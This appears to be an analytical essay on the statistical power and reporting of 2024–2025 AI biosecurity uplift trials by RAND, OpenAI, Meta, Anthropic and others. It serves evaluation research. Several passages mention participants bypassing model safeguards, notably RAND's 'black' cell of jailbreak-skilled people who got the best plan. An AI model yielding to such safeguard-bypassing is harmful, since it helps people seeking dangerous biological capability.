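cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss = exp(δz − δ²/2)

where z is the threshold in standard errors and δ is the true effect in standard errors, here 1.768. The right-hand side is the likelihood ratio for a result exactly at the threshold. If a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, for example, it makes sense to raise the alarm only when the data favour a real effect by at least four to one.

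| One-sided threshold | Power | Chance of a miss | Cost of a false alarm, relative to a miss, that would justify the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9% | 91% | 49 |
| 0.005 | 21% | 79% | 20 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 45% | 3.8 |
| 0.10 | 69% | 31% | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 82% | 18% | 0.9 |
| 0.50 | 96% | 4% | 0.2 |

A significance threshold of 0.20 is roughly right when a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. The conventional 0.05 suits someone who thinks a false alarm is nearly four times as bad as a miss. A threshold of 0.001, which comes from correcting for 50 tests, would make sense if a false alarm were 49 times as bad, which is the opposite of OpenAI's view. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to raise the alarm at almost any positive difference.

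A sceptic can defend stricter thresholds. Someone who gives the effect only a 10% chance should divide the last column by nine, and could then use 0.05 even if they thought a miss was more than twice as bad as a false alarm. False alarms also do damage. Paskov and colleagues warn that weak studies can lead to needlessly burdensome obligations as well as false confidence. And a loose threshold works only with one or two main outcomes, because 50 tests at 0.20 would produce about ten false alarms even if the model gave no uplift.

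### How many people it takes to rule out a margin

In an equivalence test, the 5% error rate limits the chance of declaring a dangerous model safe. If the model really has no effect, the number of people needed is

n per arm = 2 × (z for the threshold + z for the power)² / margin²

with the margin in standard deviations. For a margin of 0.5, a one-sided threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, this is 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.25, or about 50 people in each arm. The numbers rise steeply for smaller margins, and they are four times as large if the model has a real effect half the size of the margin:

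| Margin (standard deviations) | People per arm if the true effect is zero | People per arm if the true effect is half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 550 |
| 0.2 | 310 | 1,240 |
| 0.1 | 1,240 | 4,950 |

The last column may be more realistic, since a model that answers questions well probably helps at least a little. A developer who expects a small, tolerable uplift needs a far larger trial to show that it is tolerable.

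With 25 people in each arm, OpenAI could expect to rule out a margin of 0.70 standard deviations in either cohort. It would have needed twice as many people to rule out 0.5. RAND would have needed about 62 cells, or 186 people, for an 80% chance of ruling out an average uplift of half a point, assuming the same spread of scores and split between arms. The biological part of Amazon's trial compared 49 people who had the model from the start with 90 who didn't, enough to rule out about 0.44 standard deviations. If scores on its 11-point scales had a standard deviation of 2, Amazon's 10% margin would be half a standard deviation. Amazon would then have had enough people to test whether the uplift on a given metric was smaller than its margin, instead of only whether it was larger.

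Yes-or-no outcomes require more people. If 4% of people succeed with or without a model, a trial needs about 300 people in each arm to rule out an increase of 4 percentage points. Ruling out a doubling takes about 620 in each arm, even though doubling 4% is also an increase of 4 points, because the 4% is itself an estimate and doubling it doubles any error in it.

### Gaining precision without more people

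Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants. OpenAI stopped at 100 because of money, time and the danger of spreading information. Those reasons apply to any biosecurity trial, and vetting adds to the work. Amazon invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered, and checked each of them by hand to end up with 527 usable participants. They produced roughly 700 plans, each of which received at least four expert reviews, or about 2,800 in total. The developer may also update the model before a long trial ends.

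One inexpensive way to increase a trial's power is to give everyone a practice task with no sensitive content before randomisation and adjust for the scores. If practice scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, the adjustment removes about half the variance in final scores (0.7² = 0.49), which increases power about as much as doubling the number of participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends balancing the arms on expertise and experience with AI, which helps for the same reason. Recruiting more similar people also reduces the spread of scores, but then the result applies to a narrower group.

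Where graders disagree, more consistent marking also reduces the number of participants a trial needs. That number is inversely proportional to the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences between participants. Raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the number of participants needed by more than a third. The guidelines suggest a minimum reliability of 0.70. Amazon brought in an extra expert when two graders' scores were at least 3 points apart on an 11-point scale.

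Amazon also used some participants twice. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Their first-day plans doubled the size of the control group for the main comparison, which reduced that comparison's standard error by about 14%. The before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret because no group revised its plans without the model, so part of any improvement could have come from the second day of work. Having the control-only group return for a second day would have fixed this, but it would have required more sessions and more grading.

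In interviews for a RAND-led project, Paskov and colleagues identified nine methodological challenges and nine possible solutions. Most concern what a trial measures and whom it recruits, and none covers statistical estimation, but several of the solutions would also improve precision. Some interviewees recommended scoring the separate steps of a long task, so that partial progress is recorded. One suggested piloting trials with AI agents, which could expose badly designed tasks before any person sees them.

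Interviewees also proposed shared libraries of standard tasks. If developers used the same tasks and published averages, standard deviations and group sizes, others could combine their results. Four comparable trials, each with 25 people per arm, could together rule out a margin of about 0.35 standard deviations, half the margin that one such trial could rule out alone.

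## Could the trials have missed an effect for reasons other than size?

A trial with thousands of participants can still miss a real effect if its design keeps the effect from showing up in the scores. Confidence intervals don't account for this kind of flaw, and a larger trial with the same flaw would only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

Drug trials have the same problem. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of an international guideline, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference shows that a trial has this ability. A null result could mean either that the drug doesn't work or that the trial couldn't have detected its effect. For example, standard antidepressants, which the guideline regards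 as effective, don't consistently beat a placebo even in well-controlled trials.

Researchers who want to show that a drug works have a strong reason to run a careful trial, because most mistakes make differences harder to detect. The FDA guideline warns that this incentive may be much weaker when researchers hope to find no difference, as a developer does when testing its own model for danger.

### A third arm with help that works

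The guideline recommends adding an arm that receives a treatment known to work. To show that a drug doesn't cause a certain side effect, researchers should ordinarily include another drug that does cause it. In an uplift trial, participants in this arm could use the internet and consult a human expert. According to Paskov and colleagues, some uplift studies already give their comparison groups access to human experts. If an adviser clearly improved people's scores and a chatbot didn't, the null result would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot had little or no effect. If the adviser made no difference either, the tasks or the scoring would be suspect.

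Neither 2024 trial had such an arm. RAND would have learned little from an extra arm of four cells, because its comparisons of four cells with four others had 80% power only for true gains of about 1.5 to 2.5 points. OpenAI could have detected an adviser's effect of 0.70 standard deviations by adding 25 people to each cohort.

A record of similar trials that regularly detected effects can also establish assay sensitivity. No such record existed for uplift trials in January 2024. Gupta and colleagues have since found material uplift in radiological planning, using written plans that experts graded without knowing who had used the model. This shows that scores for written plans can reflect a model's help. But a record can establish assay sensitivity only for trials of a very similar design, and Amazon's trial differed from RAND's in its participants, model and scoring.

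A weaker check is whether more skilled people scored higher in the 2024 trials. OpenAI found that on two of the five tasks, GPT-4 raised students to the level of experts working without it, which implies that the experts started ahead. RAND's least experienced teams also did badly. The scores evidently reflected skill, but years of training probably help more than a 2023 chatbot, so the trials could still have missed a chatbot's effect.

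### Refusals and low scores at RAND

Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their participants' lack of expertise or the study's design could have produced a null result whether or not the models were dangerous. LLM A also refused many detailed questions, and most of the cells using it said they had searched the internet instead.

Refusals bias the measured uplift towards zero, much as a drug trial underestimates a drug's effect when patients skip their pills. If refusals blocked half of LLM A's help, the upper bound on its average uplift would be 3.1 points without refusals, compared with 1.57 points with them.

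LLM B refused less often, but it gave information in small pieces, and one cell sometimes needed four or five attempts to get an answer. Checking the answers took more time. This extra work is a drawback of using the model, so it belongs in the estimate. The LLM B cell in the first scenario was pleased with the information it got, but its plan scored the lowest of the twelve main plans.

All twelve plans scored low, between about 2 and 5 on a scale of 1 to 9. But there was no floor effect, which occurs when a test is so hard that nearly everyone scores at the bottom, where improvements don't show. The internet-only plans averaged 3.5, well above the minimum, and had more than 5 points of room to improve.

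The scoring could still have hidden partial improvements. In the third scenario, the LLM A cell's operational rating was 4.50, compared with 3.00 for the internet-only cell. But its biological rating was only 1.25, so its viability score was 2.37. An operational rating of 3.00 would have given it 1.94, so the extra 1.5 points added only 0.43. They would have added 0.80 if the cell had matched the internet-only cell's biological rating of 4.25. Scoring plans this way makes sense if an attack needs both parts to work, but it biases the result towards zero when a model helps with only one. Walsh suggested comparing the reasons why plans failed, which a single score doesn't record.

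### Differences between RAND's teams

Differences in team skill mainly add noise, because random assignment gives every arm the same chance of getting a strong team. But with only four internet-only cells, one unusual team can affect the result. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and Mouton and colleagues suspected that it had underperformed. Both cells with a model scored higher. Without that scenario, the cells with a model would have averaged 0.57 points below the internet-only cells instead of 0.22, so this team's low score probably made the models look better.

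Team make-up also limits how far the result applies. RAND aimed to give each main cell a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. A team with its own biologist has less to gain from a chatbot's biology knowledge than a team without one.

RAND did test some less experienced people. It added two "crimson" cells to the third scenario, whose members had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The one with LLM A scored 2.12 and the one with LLM B scored 1.25, while the scenario's main cells scored between 2.37 and 3.57. (RAND's figures for the second crimson cell conflict, since the separate ratings it prints, 3.00 and 1.25, give a viability score of 1.94.)

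These scores suggest that the models didn't make up for missing expertise, but they can't show whether the models helped, because no crimson cell worked with the internet alone. There was also a floor effect, since no plan can score below 1. LLM A could have added at most 1.12 points to the first cell's score, and LLM B at most 0.25 to the second's (or 0.94, if the separate ratings are right).

RAND added a "black" cell after seeing other teams struggle to get useful answers. Its members were skilled at bypassing models' safeguards but lacked biological or operational experience. They worked on the third scenario with LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 cells.

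The black cell started and finished later than the others. Only four judges scored its plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have left the black cell at about 4.7, still 1.4 points above the average main cell with a model. Given how much the main cells varied, about 8% of ordinary cells would score at least that high.

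Mouton and colleagues concluded from the chat logs and conversations with the team that its success came mainly from careful reading of the scientific literature. They may be right, but no similar team was limited to the internet, so nobody can say how that team would have done without the model.

### Refusals, missing tools and marking at OpenAI

OpenAI noticed that the students spent much of their time trying to get around the standard GPT-4's safeguards. An automated search found refusals in about 10% of students' conversations and 1% of experts', though these counts include a few technical errors. The safeguards bias the students' result towards zero as a measure of what GPT-4 could do.

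Refusals probably don't explain the whole gap between the cohorts, however. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, so refusals would have had to remove about 70% of the students' benefit to account for the difference. They could have done that only by blocking the most important questions or discouraging students from asking them. The time lost to refusals was probably a minor problem, since the median student finished with almost two hours to spare.

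Neither version of GPT-4 could browse the web or use other tools, and OpenAI thought this access might have made the model noticeably more useful. The lack of it also biases the result towards zero, although participants could search the web themselves.

Using the model was optional, and a small share of people in the GPT-4 arms never did. Suppose 3 of the 25 experts with access ignored it and gained nothing. The average gain of 0.88 points would then mean an average gain of 1.0 among the 22 who used it. Leaving out the non-users would create a different bias, because people who ignore a chatbot may be the ones who already know the answers.

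Any cheating with AI in the internet-only arm would also have narrowed the gap. About half of the students used language models every day outside the trial. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating to be far more common in such studies than in drug trials, where patients can't easily get the drug elsewhere. OpenAI threatened to disqualify anyone who used AI without permission, and doesn't report any cases.

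The students were more experienced than OpenAI had intended, so their result may not apply to beginners. It isn't clear whether beginners would gain more or less. They have more to learn from a model, but another interviewee thought complete novices would gain little until they learned how to use AI. OpenAI found no effect of previous experience with language models on accuracy, but its groups were too small to rule one out.

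The marking scheme, which gave no credit for steps after an early mistake, could bias the result in either direction. Suppose a museum plan has five steps, people get each step right 60% of the time, and the examiners stop counting at the first mistake. The average person gets credit for 1.4 steps. A chatbot that raises success on the last step to 90% adds only 0.04 credited steps, because few people get that far without a mistake. The same improvement on the first step adds 0.69. If each step were marked separately, either improvement would add 0.3.

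### What the model could do and what the product did

Refusals and non-use are flaws only if the aim is to measure what a model could do, because real users also encounter refusals and can choose not to use a chatbot. OpenAI argued that optional use was "arguably in line with real misuses", since an attacker might wrongly dismiss language models. The trials may therefore have estimated the effect of the products available at the time fairly well, but underestimated what the models could do without restrictions. The table gives the likely direction of the error for each purpose.

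| Feature of the trial | As an estimate of what the model could do | As an estimate of what the product did |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals to RAND's teams and OpenAI's students | Too low | Fair |
| Freedom to ignore the model | Too low | Fair |
| No browsing or tools for GPT-4 | Too low | Too low, if the product had them |
| Research-only GPT-4 for OpenAI's experts | Fair | Too high |
| Guidance on using the models well | Closer to the truth | Possibly too high |

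Which estimate matters depends on the decision. A company releasing a chatbot with reliable safeguards needs to know what the chatbot does with them in place. If attackers can remove or bypass the safeguards, the company also needs to know what the model could do without them. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends testing models both with and without safeguards, but RAND tested models only with them.

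Estimates for products also go out of date quickly. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing far more requests after an update. Another complained that studies measure how well people use AI now, although safety decisions often depend on how well they will use the same model after a few years of practice.

### What could have inflated the scores

GPT-4's long answers may have raised the completeness scores in OpenAI's trial, as OpenAI suspected, and made the model look more helpful than it was. In one example, the research-only model listed 18 items where the standard model listed 10. Length probably doesn't explain all of the experts' gain, since they improved about as much in accuracy as in completeness.

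Participants also knew whether they had the model, and their expectations may have affected how hard they worked. The human graders weren't told, but they may sometimes have recognised a chatbot's style in the answers. OpenAI also used an automated grader based on one of its own models, though only as a third check after two human experts had agreed on the scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites evidence that such graders can recognise answers from related models and score them more generously.

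## How were the null results reported and used?

Both 2024 reports contain a firm conclusion and a warning against relying on it. People who repeated the conclusion often left out the warning, and so did RAND in its own publicity.

### What the two reports claimed

In their key findings, Mouton and colleagues state that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" the capability frontier of language models. In their conclusions, they write that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". These claims are hard to reconcile, because showing that planning was beyond the models would have largely ruled out one kind of risk. Their most accurate statement comes at the very end of the report, where they write that, within the limits of their method, they "did not identify any substantial advantage" from using a model.

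The report warns that the sample was small only when discussing the 0.22-point drop in the scores of cells with a model. It says the drop was not significant, possibly because of the sample size. A reader could take this to mean that a larger trial might have shown that models make plans worse. The report doesn't add that the small sample could equally have hidden an improvement.

The phrase "capability frontier" echoes research on office work that RAND cites. In one study, consultants with a language model produced work that was more than 40% better on tasks within the model's abilities. On tasks beyond the model's abilities, consultants with a model were 19% less likely to reach the right answer. The model made a difference on both kinds of task, so a null result doesn't show which side of the frontier a task is on.

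RAND also had evidence that didn't depend on significance tests. The chat logs contained no critical information that gave the cells with a model a meaningful advantage, and the most worrying answers generally matched material already online. Mouton and colleagues also noted that a terrorism database lists only 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 attacks over 50 years. (They print this as 0.0001%, but it is about 0.017%.) The chat logs are direct evidence of whether the models helped, but the attack counts are weak evidence of how much a chatbot adds, because they show how rare such attacks were before chatbots existed.

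OpenAI was more careful about its own result. It called the uplift "at most" mild and too small to be conclusive. It also wrote that access to the research-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". That wording fits the experts' scores better than "no effect" does.

OpenAI was less careful about RAND's result. It said that Mouton and colleagues had concluded that language models do not increase access to information. OpenAI suggested several reasons why its own conclusion differed, including its unrestricted model, larger sample and shorter tasks, but there may have been no real difference to explain. If the average scores of OpenAI's experts had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their gain in accuracy was 0.59 standard deviations, compared with −0.25 for RAND's cells. That gap is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

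OpenAI also cited RAND to support the idea that the public version of GPT-4, with its extra safeguards, might not give the same uplift. RAND's trial was too small to provide much support, because it would usually have missed an effect of 0.59 standard deviations.

### From the reports to the headlines

RAND dropped most of the qualifications when it publicised the study. In a newsletter item from 25 January, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND wrote that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack" and suggested that they "do not increase the operational risk" of one. RAND was a little more cautious in a catalogue abstract, where it wrote that using the models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". However, the trial measured the quality of plans, not the risk of an attack.

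The newsletter's conclusion follows from the scores only under three assumptions. The first is that the lack of a significant difference in the trial means the models made no difference to the plans. The second is that a model can't help an attacker in any other way, such as with laboratory work, which RAND did not test. The third is that the two models RAND tested in summer 2023 represent every model available in January 2024.

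Walsh objected mainly to drawing conclusions about attacks from evidence about plans. He quoted RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" and said this might be an overstatement, because the study had looked only at planning. He thought OpenAI might have overstated its result too, by describing a test of access to information as one of "biological threat creation accuracy". In his view, policymakers should treat both reports as a guide to designing better studies, not as definitive findings.

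The publicity did include one warning, about future models. The newsletter ended by saying that research should continue as the technology evolves. DailyAI (2024), a technology news site, quoted Christopher Mouton, who led the study, as saying that today's models can't close the knowledge gap but future ones might. This warning is reasonable, but it treats the result for current models as settled. A reader who saw only these accounts would have had no reason to suspect that twelve teams were too few to detect a half-point improvement.

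DailyAI gave the title of RAND's report as "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". The actual title is more neutral, so this was probably the headline of RAND's press release. The site correctly quoted the finding of "no statistically significant difference", then told readers it meant that ChatGPT won't tell them anything they "can't already Google". RAND had not named the models it tested, so nobody outside the project could tell whether ChatGPT was one of them.

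The same article presented the study as confirming the views of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun had argued that a chatbot might save some time over a search engine, but that an attacker would still have to do the hard laboratory work. RAND's trial had no laboratory work, so it couldn't confirm that part of the argument. It didn't measure time saved either, since every cell had the same seven weeks.

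News coverage of OpenAI's trial was closer to the original. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* kept the company's phrase, "at most a mild uplift". The headline of Anders (2024), *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, presented an uncertain estimate as a small but definite effect. Anders also relayed a suspicion from the technology site Gizmodo that OpenAI wanted to calm policymakers. OpenAI published its raw data, so readers can check the analysis.

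People who worry about catastrophic risks welcomed RAND's result as evidence on a disputed question. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, said the experiment suggests that existing models don't make it easier to plan an attack. "Suggests" is fair, but "finds no effect" in the title is too strong, because the trial only supports the claim that there was no significant effect.

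### Two more trials in 2024

Meta ran an uplift trial before releasing its Llama 3 models. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. Teams had either no formal training or a moderate amount. Experts scored each plan at four stages of the attack, discussed their scores, and combined them into one overall score.

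Meta's trial fixed some weaknesses of the earlier ones. Llama 3 could search the web, run code and draw on a library of hundreds of scientific papers, whereas OpenAI's participants used GPT-4 without tools. Meta also ran a preliminary study and a power analysis, and said its sample was large enough. Meta found no significant uplift and judged that releasing the models was unlikely to increase the risk of biological or chemical attacks.

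Meta did not report how many teams took part, how far apart the two groups' scores were, or how much the scores varied. The power analysis doesn't replace these figures, because whether a sample is large enough depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. Ten teams per arm would be enough to detect an effect of 1.25 standard deviations, while an effect of 0.2 would take nearly 400 per arm. Meta could have described either sample as sufficient. It did report that a separate trial on cyberattacks had 62 participants.

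Meta added that the result held when it analysed the two sizes of Llama 3 separately and when it separated chemical from biological scenarios. These analyses are weak confirmation, because smaller groups make a null result more likely. If the full trial had 80% power to detect some effect, an analysis of half the teams in each arm would have only about 51% power to detect it.

This null result mattered more than most because Meta released Llama 3's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that such releases are often irreversible. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add safeguards if a later trial finds a danger, but Meta could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

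Anthropic also tested its Claude 3 models in 2024, and its *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) includes the assessments of catastrophic risk that the company had promised in its safety policy. According to Peppin and colleagues, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" compared with using the internet alone, but did not specify the sample size or the participants' expertise, or make clear whether the uplift was statistically significant.

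"Minor" could describe very different findings, depending on the sample size. With ten people in each arm, a gain of half a standard deviation would not be statistically significant, and the true effect could be more than twice as large. With 200 in each arm, the same gain would be highly significant and the estimate fairly precise.

### What a reader needs to know

To judge a null result, a reader needs the number of independent results in each arm, the observed difference, its standard error and a margin. The three trials with clearly null results compare as follows:

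| Information | RAND | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent results per arm | 4 without a model, 8 with one | 25 in each cohort | Not given |
| Observed difference | −0.22 points | +0.88 (experts' accuracy), +0.25 (students') | Not given |
| Standard error | Can be calculated from the scores | Can be calculated from the raw data | Not given |
| Detectable effect | About 1.0 point (too optimistic) | "Very large", with no figure | Not given |
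| Margin | None | None | None given |
| Models tested | Not named | Named | Named |

RAND and OpenAI did fairly well by comparison. Their summaries overstated the results, but they published enough for others to see this. Meta didn't publish enough for outsiders to calculate an upper bound. Even the observed difference and its test statistic would have helped, because dividing the difference by the statistic gives the standard error.

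Security is a good reason to withhold tasks and answers, but not sample sizes or standard errors, which can't help anyone build a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that party.

STREAM's 28 criteria cover benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that a model answers by itself. STREAM also gives preliminary advice on uplift trials in an appendix, based on interviews with people who have run them. It asks researchers to make clear what their trial does and doesn't have the power to show, especially when limited resources keep the sample small. It also says that small trials can still be valuable if researchers don't overstate their conclusions. RAND's detectable effect and OpenAI's remark about "very large" effects partly meet the request for clarity about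 power, but Meta's assurance that its sample was sufficient does not.

In its appendix, STREAM also asks researchers to report how they recruited participants, what AI training the participants received, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how they tried to stop the control group from cheating. OpenAI had reported all of this in some detail eighteen months before STREAM appeared. Uplift trials have no standard reporting guidelines of their own, so STREAM refers researchers to CONSORT, the standard guidelines for medical trials.

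One of the 28 criteria would be particularly useful for null results. Under it, developers should state what findings would have led them to a different conclusion, and whether they registered this beforehand. In an uplift trial, that would mean stating the margin. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports on three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against the standard. None of the three companies stated concretely what would have falsified its conclusions. The comparison covered only benchmarks, but the companies were among the most open in the industry.

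Reed and colleagues also give an example of how a missing detail can produce a misleading null. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI used a version of the test that required one correct answer per question. When the test's makers ran their recommended version, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have had a ceiling that hid the improvement, and a reader who didn't know which version OpenAI had used would have concluded that the newer model was no better.

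Walsh warned that companies that fund studies of their own models will seem to have a conflict of interest, while independent researchers may not get access to unreleased models like OpenAI's research-only GPT-4. Full reporting reduces how much readers have to take on trust, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

### From "not significant" to "no added risk"

In January 2024, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises the US Congress, concluded that language models "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". Its stated reason was that the models provide no information beyond what is on the internet. Peppin and colleagues quote this conclusion to support their own reading of the trials. OpenAI's report came out on the last day of that month, so the commission is unlikely to have relied on it.

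The commission's sentence makes sense whether "significantly" means "by an important amount" or "by more than chance would explain". However, its reasoning is about whether the information is new, and a model can help without telling people anything new, as a good librarian does by saving readers time and steering them away from bad sources. Researchers run uplift trials to find out whether chatbots help in a similar way.

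Peppin and colleagues more explicitly draw conclusions about risk from statistical significance. They review the trials by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with an earlier classroom exercise. None of these studies measured risk, but they conclude that access to information through current models "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack compared with the internet alone. Beneath a table of the studies, they write that every comparison with the internet found a "non-significant increase in risk". However, RAND found a small decrease in plan quality, and the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

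Several null results are stronger evidence than one, but not by much if the trials are small. Suppose models do help, and three independent trials each have a 20% chance of detecting the effect. All three will give null results 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Peppin and colleagues note that one firm, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three trials that had an internet-only comparison, so the trials may share weaknesses in design.

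By 2024, a US executive order and the European Union's AI Act both referred to biological risks from AI, and governments and companies were spending heavily on tests. In their review, Peppin and colleagues also asked whether the evidence justified this attention and spending. In effect, they put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that AI increases the risk, asking them to specify how and to support the claim with a sound test.

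In a 2023 classroom exercise, Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students without scientific training question chatbots about biological attacks. They concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible". But no group worked with the internet alone, so the exercise couldn't show that the chatbots added anything. Their conclusion went at least as far beyond the evidence as any that readers drew from the null results.

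Peppin and colleagues also stress that information is only one of many things an attacker needs. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials, and they knew of no study linking better information to success in the later stages. They recommend studying the whole chain from intention to attack and object to rules that require tests of doubtful validity.

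The null results support the claim that nobody had shown a meaningful increase in risk, but not the claim that there was none. Peppin and colleagues describe the existing studies as nascent, often speculative and limited in method, which makes them poor evidence for either side. Putting the burden of proof on those who assert a risk is a decision about how to act when the evidence is weak. It can be sensible if precautions are expensive and the danger is small, but the null results can't establish whether the danger is small.

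Later researchers have sometimes misdescribed what RAND tested. Gupta and colleagues cite RAND's result correctly, but then describe the RAND study, by Mouton and colleagues, as a two-arm test of GPT-4. The study had three arms and tested two models that RAND never identified, so this description presents a null result for two unnamed models as a null result for GPT-4.

By the end of 2025, RAND was publishing a very different message. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that flawed safety assessments "may create a false sense of security" and so make the use of biological weapons more likely. In the abstract, they criticise inadequate benchmarks and the assumption that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop attackers who have only written instructions, though they don't single out the 2024 trials. Many of the more reassuring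 readings of the null results depended on a similar assumption, that laboratory work would remain an obstacle whatever a chatbot could explain.

Brent and McKelvey based their conclusion partly on conversations with three models from 2024, all newer than those RAND had tested, so the two RAND publications don't necessarily conflict. Their method also has the weakness that Peppin and colleagues found in the classroom exercise, which is the lack of an internet-only arm. The conversations are evidence of what the models could explain, but not of how much better a person would do with a model than without one.

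## What have larger and later trials found?

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting biological procedures in a real laboratory. About half could use the leading language models. Hong and colleagues report this trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* and describe it as the largest of its kind. They avoided several weaknesses of the 2024 trials by registering their main outcome in advance, using models without safety classifiers, and not telling the assessors which participants had access to a model. They planned for 90% power, but the trial had far less.

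### How the power disappeared

The internet-only arm had 76 people. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then up to 39 laboratory sessions of four hours each, with no instruction except on safety. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Five people did so in the internet-only arm (6.6%) and four in the arm with models (5.2%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

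Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one, which required about 75 people in each arm. The sample size calculation was correct, but the assumed rates were much too high. In pilot simulations, the internet-only success rates for the three core tasks were 53%, 58.5% and 42%. In the trial, they were 55%, about 18% and about 12%. Because the main outcome required success on all three tasks, the errors in the second and third estimates compounded.

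Outside experts and skilled forecasters also overestimated the rates, predicting 12% without a model and 27% with one. At those rates, the planned test would have had about 77% power.

Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the internet-only arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 2 here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. These power estimates are close to what the z-test in the original plan would give. That test was unreliable with so few successes, so before learning who was in which arm, they switched to Fisher's exact test, which has only about 23% power for an odds ratio of 2.

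### Nine successes

The number of successes limits a trial like this more than the number of people. With 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

The two terms for the successes add up to 0.45, and the two terms for the number of people subtract less than 0.03. If 1,530 people had taken part and still only nine had succeeded, the interval for the ratio would have been slightly wider.

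The trial's own results show the same pattern. All six rows in this table come from the same 153 people, but the intervals widen as success becomes rarer:

| Outcome | Internet only | With a model | Ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary task | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| First core task (cell culture) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.06 |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
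| Third core task | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| Final task | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |

Adding participants would increase a trial's power only because more of them would succeed. The next table shows the effects that a one-sided z-test with 80% power could detect at different internet-only success rates.

| Success rate without a model | Rate with a model that 76 people per arm could detect | People per arm needed to detect a doubling |
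|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (assumed) | 36% | 68 |
| 12% (forecast) | 28% | 124 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 20% | 250 |
| 1% | 10% | 1,800 |

At the observed rate, a model would have had to triple people's chances for the trial to be likely to notice.

The main result rules out the planned effect in percentage points but not as a ratio. The trial was designed to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is 21.6 points or a ratio of about 2.15. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, but the interval for the ratio includes 2.15. The result therefore gives little reassurance to someone concerned with expected harm, for whom doubling a small chance matters.

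### Recovering information from the failures

A person who fails at the last step and a person who never starts both count as failures. By the formula for the information lost to a cut-off, a success rate of 6% preserves about a quarter of the information in a full scale of ability. On that estimate, the main outcome provided about as much information from 153 people as a full scale would from 38.

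Hong and colleagues tried two ways of getting more from the data after the main result came out null. The first was the hierarchical model, which pools results across tasks. Besides its estimate for the three-task sequence, the model estimates a 1.42-fold increase in success on a hypothetical "typical" task of the same kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result's interval has the same upper end by coincidence.) A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the model's starting assumptions. The model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect on such a task is positive.

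The second approach was to divide four of the tasks into 22 steps and record how far each person got. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people reached the step in the model arm than in the control arm. For each task, the probability that the models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

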